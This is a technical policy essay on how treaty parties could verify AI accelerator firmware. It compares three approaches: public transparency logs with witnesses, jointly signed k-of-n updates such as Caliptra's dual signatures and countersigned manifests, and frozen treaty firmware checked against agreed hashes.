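The strongest evidence of motive predates AI chips. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. For decades the company sold machines whose encryption the agencies could break to more than a hundred countries. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in 2020, drawing on internal histories. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden also describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign buyers, adding surveillance tools and sending it on. Neither case involved a court ordering a vendor to sign anything, but both show that a state will go to great trouble to alter equipment its rivals depend on.

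Trump's terms for the H200 will not reassure a Chinese buyer who knows this history. Taiwanese factories assemble the chips, but the US government requires them to pass through the United States on their way to China so that it can collect a 25% tariff, according to The Business Times. This route gives American agencies a chance to handle the hardware. They would not need physical access if whoever holds the signing key cooperated, because altered firmware could arrive as an ordinary update. The operator would still have to install it.

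There is no public case of a GPU vendor signing firmware that falsified a chip's reports, whether by order, through theft or by mistake. That is only weak evidence of safety, because the public learns of secret orders through leaks and lawsuits. If governments had issued five such orders, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming known, the chance that none had come to light would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The same reasoning does not support what China's regulator alleged about the H20, because the regulator could have had the chips tested in its own laboratories and published a reproducible result for engineers elsewhere to check.

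## The case for public firmware logs

A vendor that alters firmware for one customer runs little risk of exposure, because nobody else receives the file. With a public firmware log, chips or verifiers would accept a release only if its hash appeared in a public list from which nobody can quietly remove entries. The vendor would keep its signing key and could still release any firmware it liked, but a version altered for one customer would leave a record that anyone could find.

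Sigsum, an open-source project for logging signatures, designed its log on the assumption that an attacker controls both the signer's key and the systems that distribute the signer's releases. Its design document mentions the FBI's request to Apple in the San Bernardino case. With a log, there would have been a public entry for the software even if the court had issued the order in secret, and somebody might have asked what the software was for. The log would not have stopped Apple from obeying the order.

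### From entries to a signed tree head

Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys, already publish their certificates in logs of this kind. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, this has greatly reduced the number of certificates that authorities issue wrongly. The logs arrange their entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, the operator does the following:

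1. Hash each entry, which gives *h*₀ to *h*₇.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair. The first pair gives *h*₀₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *h*₁), and four hashes remain.
3. Do the same again. Two hashes remain, *L* for the first four entries and *R* for the last four.
4. Compute the root, H(*L* ‖ *R*).
5. Sign the root together with the number of entries. The result is the tree head.

Changing any entry changes its hash, every hash above it and the root.

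An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 2, the operator supplies *h*₃, *h*₀₁ and *R*. The reader hashes the entry to get *h*₂, then computes

H(H(*h*₀₁ ‖ H(*h*₂ ‖ *h*₃)) ‖ *R*)

and compares the result with the signed root. Nobody knows a practical way to find hashes that would connect a false entry to the same root.

The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles. A log with 2²⁰ entries, or about one million, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, so the proof is 640 bytes long. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 megabytes. A GPU firmware log would be much smaller. If a vendor logged 100 files a month, the log would have 12,000 entries after ten years, and a proof would need 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

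A consistency proof shows that a later tree extends an earlier one. Suppose a reader saved the root *L* when the log had only its first four entries. The operator supplies *R*, and the reader checks that H(*L* ‖ *R*) equals the new root. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four entries, the check would fail. Trees of other sizes can take a few more hashes. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) advises readers to check consistency before they trust anything in the log, because an inclusion proof means little if the operator can rewrite the tree.

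### Two trees for two readers

A dishonest operator could keep two trees that share their first 1,000 entries but differ at entry 1,001, which is an ordinary release in one and altered firmware in the other. The operator would show the ordinary tree to the public and the altered one to its target, each with a valid signature and valid proofs. No consistency proof could connect the two tree heads, but readers would discover this only by comparing them.

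The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids logs from signing inconsistent tree heads, and Apple does not allow conflicting trees in the certificate logs it accepts. An operator under a secret government order might still break such a rule.

Independent witnesses make the deception much harder. As *tlog witness* describes the procedure, a witness remembers the latest tree head that it has checked for each log. When the operator sends a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old head to the new. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its own signature with the time. Readers then accept only tree heads with enough witness signatures. A witness does not examine the firmware, so its signature is no evidence that the firmware is safe. (Making witnesses' signatures a condition of release would bring the scheme close to joint signing.)

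The number of signatures that readers require matters a lot. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, readers require *k* signatures, and *d* witnesses are dishonest. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting trees, whereas a dishonest one can sign both. Two conflicting trees need 2*k* signatures, and the witnesses can supply at most *n* + *d*, so the deception requires

*d* ≥ 2*k* − *n*

With five witnesses and a threshold of three, an operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting trees signed. The operator shows one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to the remaining two, and the dishonest witness signs both. With a threshold of four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

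A simpler option is for a government to run its own witness and have its verifiers accept only tree heads that this witness has signed. Its verifiers would then reject any entry outside the one history that the witness has followed, even if every other witness were dishonest.

Witnessing adds little delay. Sigsum's witnesses look for new tree heads at least once a minute and reject any that are more than five minutes old, so a signer waits at most five to ten minutes. But witnesses only keep the record consistent, so somebody, usually called a monitor, still has to read the entries and ask about any that match no announced release.

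### Logs in use

Several organisations already run logs for software or firmware. Google has one for its Pixel phones. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes another, for the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, runs on its own accelerators, called TPUs. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed that service for the security firm NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Sigsum logs accept signed hashes of any kind of data.

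| Log | Contents | Who checks | If there is no matching entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A digest of each factory image for the Pixel 6 and later | The phone's owner, with a computer | The check fails, but the phone still works |
| Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of all code on the servers | The user's device, automatically | The device sends no data |
| Private AI Compute | Hashes of the servers' application programs | Google, and auditors whom it admits | Users without that access cannot tell |
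| Sigsum | Signed hashes | The recipient's software | The software rejects the data |

Apple's enforcement is the strongest of the four for ordinary users. The user's device automatically encrypts its request so that only servers with logged measurements can read it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that researchers can use to download the software and run it in a virtual machine. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software, unless a relevant update comes out sooner, so a release can run for weeks before outsiders can study it.

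In Google's basic procedure for checking a Pixel, the phone itself supplies the digest that the owner looks up, so a badly compromised phone might supply the digest of a genuine release. This weakness also matters for GPUs.

Anderson and colleagues found that in 2025 outsiders could check Google's log only if Google gave them access to its internal systems. They also could not tell whether some programs relied on configuration files that affected security but had no log entries. In one set of sample data, the checking tool did not verify that entries were in the public log. Google said it would later let outside experts inspect the evidence. The reviewers concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but that Google as a whole could still subvert it, which is the risk that matters to a state worried about a vendor.

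### Does any accelerator vendor publish one?

As of late 2026, no company that sells AI accelerators appears to publish a firmware log with inclusion and consistency proofs. Apple comes closest among chip designers. It logs the code that runs on its own servers and publishes their start-up and security processor firmware unencrypted, but it uses those servers only for its own service. For Google's TPUs, Anderson and colleagues describe log entries for application programs but mention none for the chip's firmware.

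Nvidia's GPUs became part of a logged system in June 2026, when Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say the service uses Blackwell GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* applies the company's transparency rules to every component, from firmware to applications, and promises to publish all binaries. It doesn't say whether Nvidia's GPU firmware will have log entries. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported that the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

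If Apple does log the GPU firmware, the first such log for Nvidia's chips would be run by a customer rather than by Nvidia. It would cover only the versions in Apple's fleet, and Nvidia could still sign a different version for somebody else. Two other features of Apple's design might interest treaty negotiators. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in its fleet, and for components that an attacker could use to steal user data, it bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

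Nvidia's signed manifests already do part of a log's job. The signature proves that Nvidia approved the reference values, but not that anyone else can see them. Nvidia could give one customer's verifier a manifest that nobody else receives, and it does not appear to offer tree heads or proofs that would expose this. The security firm CENSUS, which tested H100 attestation on Google Cloud, also found that outsiders could not independently verify the firmware that trust in the system depends on.

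Outsiders could close part of this gap without Nvidia's help. An independent organisation could run a log of Nvidia's manifests, and verifiers could submit every manifest they receive. If a verifier also refused any manifest missing from the log, every manifest it accepted would be on public record. Nvidia would find the record hard to disown because it would contain Nvidia's signature.

### An entry for GPU firmware

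A log entry has to let an operator recognise a file before installing it and let a verifier recognise the same firmware in an attestation report. For an Nvidia GPU, that suggests at least these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Chip and board models | The same release can have different versions for the H100, H20 and H800 |
| Component | Separates, for example, the GSP's first loaded firmware from its main firmware |
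| Release and security version numbers | Exposes old firmware that the vendor has reissued under a new number |
| Hash of the delivered file | The operator can check a package before installing it |
| Expected measurements | The verifier can match a report to the entry |
| Hash of the file before signing | Reviewers can compare it with their own build |
| Production or development | Verifiers can reject firmware meant for test chips |
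| Status of earlier entries | Records when the vendor suspends or withdraws a manifest |

The log should also have entries for configuration files that affect security, as Anderson and colleagues recommended for Google. They also found that Google's instructions identified a set of keys by joining three text fields with spaces and hashing the result. If the fields can contain spaces, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". The same mistake in a firmware log could give two different releases the same description. Storing each field's length in front of it prevents this.

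A log entry contains no information about who runs the firmware. A military data centre could install logged releases without telling anyone which ones, although any report it sent to a foreign verifier would include that information.

### Should the chip or the verifier refuse?

A chip could enforce logging by refusing to start any firmware that arrives without proof that it is in the log. Google has demonstrated this with an emulated device, which starts a firmware image only if the image's metadata has a valid signature, the image's hash matches the metadata, and a valid tree head and inclusion proof are present.

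The extra data need not be large. A 640-byte proof and five 64-byte signatures, one from the log and four from witnesses, come to about a kilobyte. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are larger. *tlog checkpoint* recommends ML-DSA-44, whose signatures are 2,420 bytes long, so five would take about 12 kilobytes. A security processor could probably handle either amount.

Age is a bigger problem than size. On an H100, Nvidia would have to put the check into updatable firmware, and Nvidia could later sign a version without the check. A new chip could have the check in its ROM and the witnesses' keys in fuses. But the chip may run for many years, and witnesses may close down or lose their keys in that time. If too many did, the chip could never accept another security fix.

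Alternatively, the verifier can check the log, as an iPhone does with Private Cloud Compute, and reject the chip if no entry matches the measurements in the report. This needs no new hardware and could work with H100s already in use, and the verifier can replace a failed witness at any time. It also suits a sealed site, because Sigsum's proofs come with the file and a verifier there can check them without the outside connection that Nvidia's online services require.

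Verifier enforcement protects only those who check, because a chip can run unlogged firmware when nobody requests a report. It also relies on the report to identify the firmware correctly, and a signer who could change what the chip measures would make the verifier look up the wrong log entry.

Starting with the verifier makes more sense for a treaty, because the foreign state already decides which reports to accept and would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. Enforcement in the chip would be useful later, mainly because it would also cover the periods between reports.

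### Logged but malicious

The main objection is that a public record doesn't make firmware harmless. A vendor under orders could put a hidden function into an ordinary release for all customers and have it act only on certain chips. The log would contain a single unremarkable entry. The vendor would at least have to give the hidden function to everyone, including researchers who might find it, but examining closed firmware is slow.

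Honest mistakes also get through. In *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, Amir (2026) reports a flaw in a system whose production software Apple promises to log. The flaw let an attacker write files with the highest privileges.

Access to source code could be a further safeguard alongside logs, because hidden functions are much easier to find in source code than in a compiled file. Apple publishes part of the source for Private Cloud Compute, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that Apple and Google have developed open-source software for the host machines in the expanded service. Nvidia could show its source code privately to reviewers from several states. But a skilled programmer can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary bug, and the reviewers, like Huawei's inspectors in Britain, might struggle to confirm that the source matches the software in use.

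Reproducible builds address that problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Compilers often insert details such as the date or a folder name, so developers have to remove these or set them to constant values. A reviewer could then compile the firmware at Nvidia's offices and compare the file's hash with the log entry, so Nvidia would not have to publish its source. Several governments could each send a reviewer and announce only whether the hashes matched.

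A match proves only that the source and the firmware correspond, so a backdoor in the source passes the test. A backdoor could also come from the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, although neither their source nor the compiler's own source contains any trace of it. Reviewers can reduce this risk by using tools they have built independently.

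The remaining safeguard is delayed activation, in which a verifier accepts a release only after its entry has been public for a fixed time, say 30 days. The timestamps on the witnesses' signatures show when the entry appeared, so the vendor cannot backdate it without the witnesses' help. This rule would be hard to enforce on a chip, because the chip has no trusted clock.

Delaying the installation of new firmware helps only if someone uses the time to examine it. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, a mismatch that comparing builds can reveal. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor 34 days after the first affected release, while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower. A 30-day delay would have ended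 four days before that, and if nobody had been running the software during the delay, there would have been no slow logins to investigate. Reviewers would therefore need test machines that run new firmware throughout the waiting period.

The delay also applies to security fixes. With a release every three to four months, a 30-day wait would leave chips on outdated firmware for a quarter to a third of the time. An exemption for emergencies would help, but a vendor under secret orders could claim that its altered firmware was an emergency fix.

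A log also does not give reviewers a veto. If they find something suspicious on the twentieth day, their government can tell its own verifiers to reject the release, but the vendor can still ship it and data centres in the other state can still install it.

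## The case for jointly signed updates

A public log shows what a vendor has released, but the vendor can still ship firmware that another government objects to. Joint signing would give that government a vote, because a chip, or the verifier that reads its reports, would accept firmware only if several independent parties had signed it.

Three linked reports from 2025 on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" probably contain the most detailed version of this idea. Their design places a small, openly documented processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check what the chip is doing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could be given the power to set this processor's rules.

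### Counting approvals

Petrie and Aarne wrote the signature check as a short program for their technical report in the series. The processor stores a list of *n* approvers, with a public key for each, and the number *k* of approvals that an update needs. When an update arrives, the processor does the following:

1. It computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes a signature from the package and looks up the approver's name. If the name is not on its list, it ignores the signature.
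3. If it has already counted that approver, it ignores the signature.
4. Otherwise, it checks the signature against the hash, using the public key from its own list. If the signature is valid, it counts the approver.
5. It goes on to the next signature. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted *k* approvers, and refuses if it runs out of signatures first.

Without step 3, one approver could send the same signature *k* times. But the program cannot check who holds each key, so it would count two keys held by one government as two approvers.

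The number of approvals required could depend on the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for changing a setting within a fixed range. With five approvers, new code might need four signatures, while three might be enough to set a reporting interval between one and 30 days. The processor would have to enforce that range, because otherwise three approvers could make a change meant to require four.

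### Forcing an update and blocking one

Getting an update accepted takes *k* keys. If *b* approvers refuse, *n* − *b* can still sign, and the update fails when that number is below *k*. Blocking therefore takes

*b* = *n* − *k* + 1

keys. The third report in the series is about international arrangements. In it, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the blocking number at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two refusals still leave three signers.

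Like the earlier comparison of one key with two, the table assumes that each year, each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a separate 1% chance of becoming unavailable.

| Rule | Keys to force an update | Keys to block one | Thieves can sign firmware | Nobody can sign a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.000005% | 0.1% |

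A 3-of-5 scheme looks best on these numbers, but they are based on the assumption that keys fail independently. That may be reasonable for lost keys, but governments refuse to sign for political reasons, and allies tend to refuse together.

A treaty between the United States and China would probably have to start from 2-of-2, so that each state could block any update and neither could force one. If they invited three other states to hold keys, a 3-of-5 rule would let the United States and any two of the newcomers overrule China, and the three newcomers together overrule both powers. Under 4-of-5, the United States could still overrule China if all three newcomers agreed, because every party has a veto only when *k* = *n*.

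Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. They mention weighted votes as a variation, and weighting can give only some parties a veto. Suppose an update needs seven votes out of ten, the United States and China have four each, and the smaller states share two. The two powers can approve an update together with eight votes, but neither can reach seven without the other. The smaller states would have little say under this rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest they could instead act together as one approver with its own veto.

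### Separate signatures and shared keys

So far each approver has had its own key and the chip has counted signatures, which lets everyone see who approved a release. The signatures add little data. In the formats CHIPS Alliance uses for Caliptra, each signer supplies a 96-byte conventional signature and a 4,627-byte quantum-resistant one, so five signers would add about 24 kilobytes.

In a threshold signature scheme, the parties instead share one secret key, and any *k* of them can together produce a single ordinary signature. Such schemes usually divide the key by hiding it in a polynomial. For *k* = 2 the polynomial is a straight line, say *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, where the secret is *f*(0) = 7. The parties receive *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 13, *f*(3) = 16 and so on. Two points determine the line, so the holders of the first two shares could recover the secret as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One share is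 not enough, because for any possible secret there is a line that passes through that point. Real schemes use very large numbers and modular arithmetic. The parties sign without reassembling the key. Each computes a partial signature from its share, and anyone can combine *k* partial signatures into a complete one.

With a threshold signature, the chip needs only one public key and doesn't have to count signatures, but the finished signature doesn't show who took part. If malicious firmware carried a valid 3-of-5 threshold signature, all five states could deny having signed it. Separate signatures therefore seem better between rivals. A threshold key would suit a group that acts as one approver, such as the smaller states in Aarne and Petrie's suggestion.

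A multisignature combines many signatures into a short one without dividing a key. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, used this method for CoSi, a system in which many independent witnesses check and log a statement before anyone's device accepts it. In the classic form of the method, witness *i* has a secret number *xᵢ* and publishes *Xᵢ* = *G*^*xᵢ*, where *G* is a fixed public element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from *Xᵢ* to *xᵢ*. To sign a statement *S*:

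1. Each witness picks a random number *vᵢ* and sends *Vᵢ* = *G*^*vᵢ*. The coordinator multiplies these together to get *V*.
2. The coordinator computes *c* = H(*V* ‖ *S*) and sends it to the witnesses.
3. Each witness returns *rᵢ* = *vᵢ* − *c xᵢ*, and the coordinator adds these up to get *r*.

The signature is the pair (*c*, *r*). To check it, a device multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get *X* and computes *G*^*r* · *X*^*c*, which equals *V* if everyone followed the steps. The device then checks that hashing the result with *S* gives *c*. The pair stays the same size however many witnesses there are. Syta and colleagues arranged the witnesses in a tree, where each one combined the results from those below it. In this arrangement, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds.

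### From treaty sensors to software updates

Arms-control engineers worked on joint authentication long before AI chips existed. A state may place a sensor on another state's territory to detect nuclear tests. The host could falsify the readings to hide a test. But if only the monitoring state can authenticate the readings, it could forge evidence of a test that never took place.

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, described a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). The data passes through a chain of two or more authentication channels. Each party contributes one channel and has to trust only that one. Only all the parties acting together could forge a reading undetected, so the scheme is equivalent to an *n*-of-*n* rule. No party has to keep any of the data secret from the others,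 so the host can see everything that leaves its territory, and an outside arbiter can confirm that a reading is genuine.

Simmons assumed that the sensor worked properly and dealt only with later tampering with its data. On an accelerator, the vendor's firmware produces the data, so a state could correctly authenticate a report that is false. Joint signing applies Simmons's principle to the code that takes the readings instead of to the readings themselves.

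A bilateral scheme can use a secret key shared by both parties, but anyone who can check a message with such a key can also forge one. This makes shared keys unworkable when many states are involved. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (Draelos, 1996) recommended public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring. Modern proposals for joint firmware signing use public keys for the same reason.

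Software researchers later applied joint signing to updates. CoSi's witnesses can make sure that a statement is public, but they may not notice that an unauthorized person has the signer's key. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) divides the work further. Witnesses check that a release follows the developer's stated policy, and separate build verifiers confirm that the program matches its source code. A release log stores the jointly signed updates. CyberScoop illustrated the intended effect with an iPhone that would reject any update without signatures from enough witnesses, even if Apple had made the update for one person under a secret court order.

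### The second signature in Caliptra

Caliptra already requires the owner's signature as well as the vendor's. In version 2.0 of the specification (July 2025), CHIPS Alliance has the manufacturer vouch that firmware is genuine and the device's owner authorise updates, through "dual signature verification of equal imposition". The companies listed as contributors are Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

The vendor and the owner sign the same header, so neither can use the other's signature to approve a different file. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* also provides for both to sign the list that describes firmware for the rest of the chip. A treaty could extend the joint-signature rule beyond the security processor through that list.

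In principle, the foreign state could take the owner's place. An accelerator in an American data centre would then need one signature from its American vendor and one from China. This would be a 2-of-2 scheme, and it would not require a new design. However, the two keys are not equally protected. Fuses fix which vendor keys the chip accepts, whereas the ROM reads the hash of the owner's keys from a register. If fuses don't determine what goes into that register, whoever controls the chip's early start-up could substitute a different key. The actual owner, such as a cloud company, would also lose its say over updates. More than one foreign state could share the owner's role by using a threshold key, if the parties could agree on a signature type that supports it.

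### Changing who may sign

While a treaty is in force, approvers can lose a key, leave the treaty or join late, so Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required.

The power to update the firmware can undo all the others. If an update needs signatures from three of five approvers, and the list of approvers is part of the firmware, three of them could sign an update that removes the other two. A rule that all five must agree to changes in the list wouldn't help if it were in the same firmware, because three approvers could delete the rule first. The check would have to be in the boot ROM or another part that updates can't change, so the parties could never repair a mistake in it.

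*Ownership Transfer*, from the open-source security chip project OpenTitan, describes a procedure for introducing a new signer. Either the chip's creator or its current owner endorses the new owner's keys by signing a manifest. A treaty would need a stricter rule, because if the vendor's endorsement alone were enough, the vendor could replace the foreign state's key with one belonging to a friendlier party.

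### Expiry dates and hostages

If a treaty only requires chips to report what they are running, operators can choose when to update, because the report will show the firmware version. Under some proposals, firmware would also enforce limits, for example on the size of a training run. An operator could then avoid a new limit by not installing the update that contains it.

Petrie and Aarne would prevent this with the kind of licence proposed for export enforcement. Each licence would name a minimum firmware version, and the processor would stop an accelerator from running on anything older. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore an update for at most three months. An isolated site could receive licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The processor also needs a trustworthy clock. If it only counted hours of use, an operator could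 leave a chip idle, save up its permitted hours, and later run it under the old rules.

Aarne and Petrie instead put an expiry date in the firmware. In their basic arrangement, all approvers must sign each update, which then lasts for perhaps three months, and a chip with expired firmware locks itself. A majority of approvers can extend the current version, so that no single approver can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign the next update.

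A state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could exploit this by refusing to sign a repair, and so remain the only state able to break the rules. If it could also block an extension, it could shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

The majority provision does not work for a treaty between two states, because a majority of two is both of them. But if either state could extend the firmware alone, it could publicly agree to stricter firmware, then secretly sign an extension of the old version and use it in some of its data centres. Chips that reported their versions would reveal this, unless the state claimed to have lost those chips. Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping each approver's key in a secure device that puts a serial number on everything it signs, but they leave the details to future research.

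They conclude that an agreement limited to verification would probably be more stable than one in which firmware enforces the rules. A state that detects a violation can respond at once, since its own chips aren't locked. Joint signing without expiry dates fits that kind of agreement better, because the approved firmware keeps running if the parties stop cooperating.

### Chips already sold

As far as public evidence shows, an H100 needs only Nvidia's signature to start firmware. Nvidia could add a joint check through an update but, as with a log check, could later sign a version without it. Petrie and Aarne expect that any such firmware would need substantial help from the chip's designer. An attacker with physical access to the chip could also defeat the check with a voltage glitch, disturbing the power supply while the chip checks a signature so that a bad one passes. Requiring five signatures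 instead of one doesn't help if the attacker can make the chip skip the final decision, although designers can have the chip repeat the check.

Threshold signatures might get around the problem, but they make more sense for a new key that the parties generate together. Cryptographers have known for more than two decades how to divide an RSA key among several parties and still produce ordinary RSA signatures. Nvidia could divide its present key among several states, and existing chips would accept the signatures as they do now. But Nvidia has held the whole key for years, and nobody could prove that it had destroyed every copy. With a jointly generated key, no party would ever have the whole key.

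New chips could check several signatures from the ROM onwards, but they would take years to displace older ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if the vendors had started in late 2026, the new chips would have displaced the old ones between 2030 and 2034. The estimate depends on computing capacity growing quickly, and slower growth would keep old chips useful for longer.

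Separate hardware could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which sits between an accelerator and the rest of the data centre and often comes from a different supplier. The treaty parties could jointly sign the card's firmware and leave the GPU's firmware to Nvidia. The card would have access to the data that passes through it but would have to rely on the GPU's own reports for much of what happened inside the GPU.

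Aarne and Petrie also describe a version for states that can't agree on any common design. Each bloc builds its own security processor to the same specification, all data goes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. This is a 2-of-2 rule in hardware, and it has the same weakness, because either bloc could stop the accelerator by deliberately making its processor's output differ.

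### Countersigning at the verifier

The parties can avoid changing the chip if they sign the reference values instead of the firmware. For an Nvidia GPU, the process could be:

1. Nvidia signs and releases firmware with its usual manifest of expected measurements.
2. Reviewers from each state examine the release and compare its hashes with the manifest.
3. Each state that approves adds its own signature to the manifest, together with the dates on which its approval starts and ends.
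4. When a chip sends a report, the verifier makes its normal checks and then looks for a manifest that matches the measurements and has at least *k* valid, current approvals.
5. If it finds none, it rejects the report.

| | Joint check in the chip | Joint check at the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Works with H100s already in use? | No | Yes |
| Can unapproved firmware run? | No | Yes, but its reports fail |
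| What happens between reports? | The check still applies | Nobody checks |
| How do the parties replace a lost key? | Through an update to every chip | By changing the verifier's list |
| What must the verifier trust? | That the check is in the hardware and works | That the chip measures its firmware correctly |

Countersigning commits both states in advance. China's verifier could reject Nvidia firmware it disliked without countersigning, but once China has signed a manifest, it can't credibly call an American data centre non-compliant for running the firmware it covers while the approval is current. The American operator knows what will pass before installing it, and a third state can check both signatures if a dispute arises.

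The end dates matter if reviewers find a serious flaw in a version everyone has approved. Without them, a host could keep running the flawed version and presenting the old approvals. With 90-day approvals, the states could let approval of that version lapse, though one state could also let approval of a sound version lapse to cause trouble. A data centre running a version whose approval had lapsed would keep working, unlike an expired chip, and the dispute would be about its reports.

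Countersigning therefore seems the better first step for a US–China treaty. It gives each side a say in which firmware is acceptable, without letting either shut down the other's chips.

### Deadlock and delayed repairs

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a release has to wait for the *k*th-fastest approver. Suppose five reviewers need 2, 3, 5, 9 and 30 days. The fix can be released on day 5 under a 3-of-5 rule, on day 9 under a 4-of-5 rule, and on day 30 under a unanimous rule. If two rivals must both sign, either can delay a repair indefinitely. How much harm this does depends on how often chips need urgent fixes.

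In a US–China treaty, fear of retaliation might limit such delays. If China held up fixes for Nvidia's chips, the United States could hold up fixes for Huawei's. This works only if both states have a similar number of chips that depend on jointly signed updates. A state with few such chips would lose little from a deadlock and could demand concessions in return for its signature.

With countersigning, the treaty could also let operators install an emergency fix immediately and give the states, say, 14 days to approve it. Reports from those chips would be provisional until then. A dishonest host could use this exemption to run firmware that nobody else had examined for up to 14 days, so the treaty would have to limit how often a host could use the exemption and require the host to hand over the exact file afterwards.

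If more than two parties share signing authority, emergency updates can require fewer signatures. For example, three of five approvers might authorise a fix for 30 days, after which it would need a fourth signature to remain valid. Without the time limit, any three approvers could avoid the four-signature requirement by calling every update an emergency.

### Signers who work together

No signing rule protects against *k* parties who agree to abuse it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a majority that approves firmware to slow the type of chip one state mainly uses. Such agreement is easier among allies. If the United States and two close allies held three of five keys, a 3-of-5 rule would give Washington almost as much control as it could have through Nvidia alone, while making the arrangement look international.

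Under a 2-of-2 scheme, China and the United States are unlikely to use firmware against each other, because the victim would also have to sign it. They could still cooperate against everyone else, for instance by approving firmware that hid violations by both of them. States outside the treaty would have reason to ask for an approver of their own, or at least for a public record of what the two countries had signed.

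An intelligence agency could also steal a rival's key instead of asking for a signature. Under 2-of-2 signing, it would need to steal only one key, because its own government already has the other. The small chance of theft in the table applies to outside thieves who start with neither key.

### Signatures on code nobody understood

A government can sign firmware without understanding it. In CoSi, 8,000 witnesses sign in two seconds, so they are running automatic checks, not reading code. These checks can show that a release is public and in the right format, but finding a hidden function takes people who know the chip.

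Adding reviewers raises the chance of finding a hidden function more than the chance of blocking the release. Suppose each of five states has an independent 20% chance of finding the function. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But under a 3-of-5 rule, blocking the release takes three refusals, and the chance that three or more states find the function is only about 6%. If only one state finds it, that state has to convince two others. It can do so by publishing a demonstration that anyone can repeat, but not by saying that its experts are worried. States might also use similar tools and miss the same things, which would lower both figures.

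Aarne and Petrie recommend a review in which the designers justify each choice to experts from every side. They point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in ways that were hard to see in the finished designs. A reviewer who asks why the designers chose a particular constant may learn more than one who only checks that the code matches its description. Such a review is much more practical for a small open processor than for all the firmware on a GPU. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing such a processor would take 10 to 40 person-years of work, a small effort for a government.

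When the parties sign Nvidia's existing firmware, each signature could state what the reviewer did. One state might attest that it had compiled the source code and obtained the same file, and another that it had read every change since the previous version. A verifier could then require at least one signature of each kind, much as CHAINIAC separates witnesses from build verifiers, so that automatic approvals would not be counted as reviews.

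## The case for frozen treaty firmware

Joint signing requires governments to decide on every release, while a freeze would require only one decision. The treaty parties would inspect a single set of firmware as thoroughly as they could, write its hashes into an annex and, for a stated period such as two years, treat any other measurement as a breach. Nvidia could still sign new versions for its other customers, but a chip covered by the treaty that ran one would fail its next check, provided the chip measured the new version correctly.

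### Inspect once, then compare

The idea resembles a method for checking the instruments that inspectors use in nuclear disarmament. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019) distinguishes functional comparisons from exact ones. In a functional comparison, experts work out what a piece of software does and look for anything beyond the agreed functions. The tools for this are often still being researched, and even a good result leaves some doubt. In an exact comparison, an inspector only checks that every bit, or the hash, matches a "golden copy" that the parties already trust. Brotz suggests doing the functional comparison once and exact comparisons after that.

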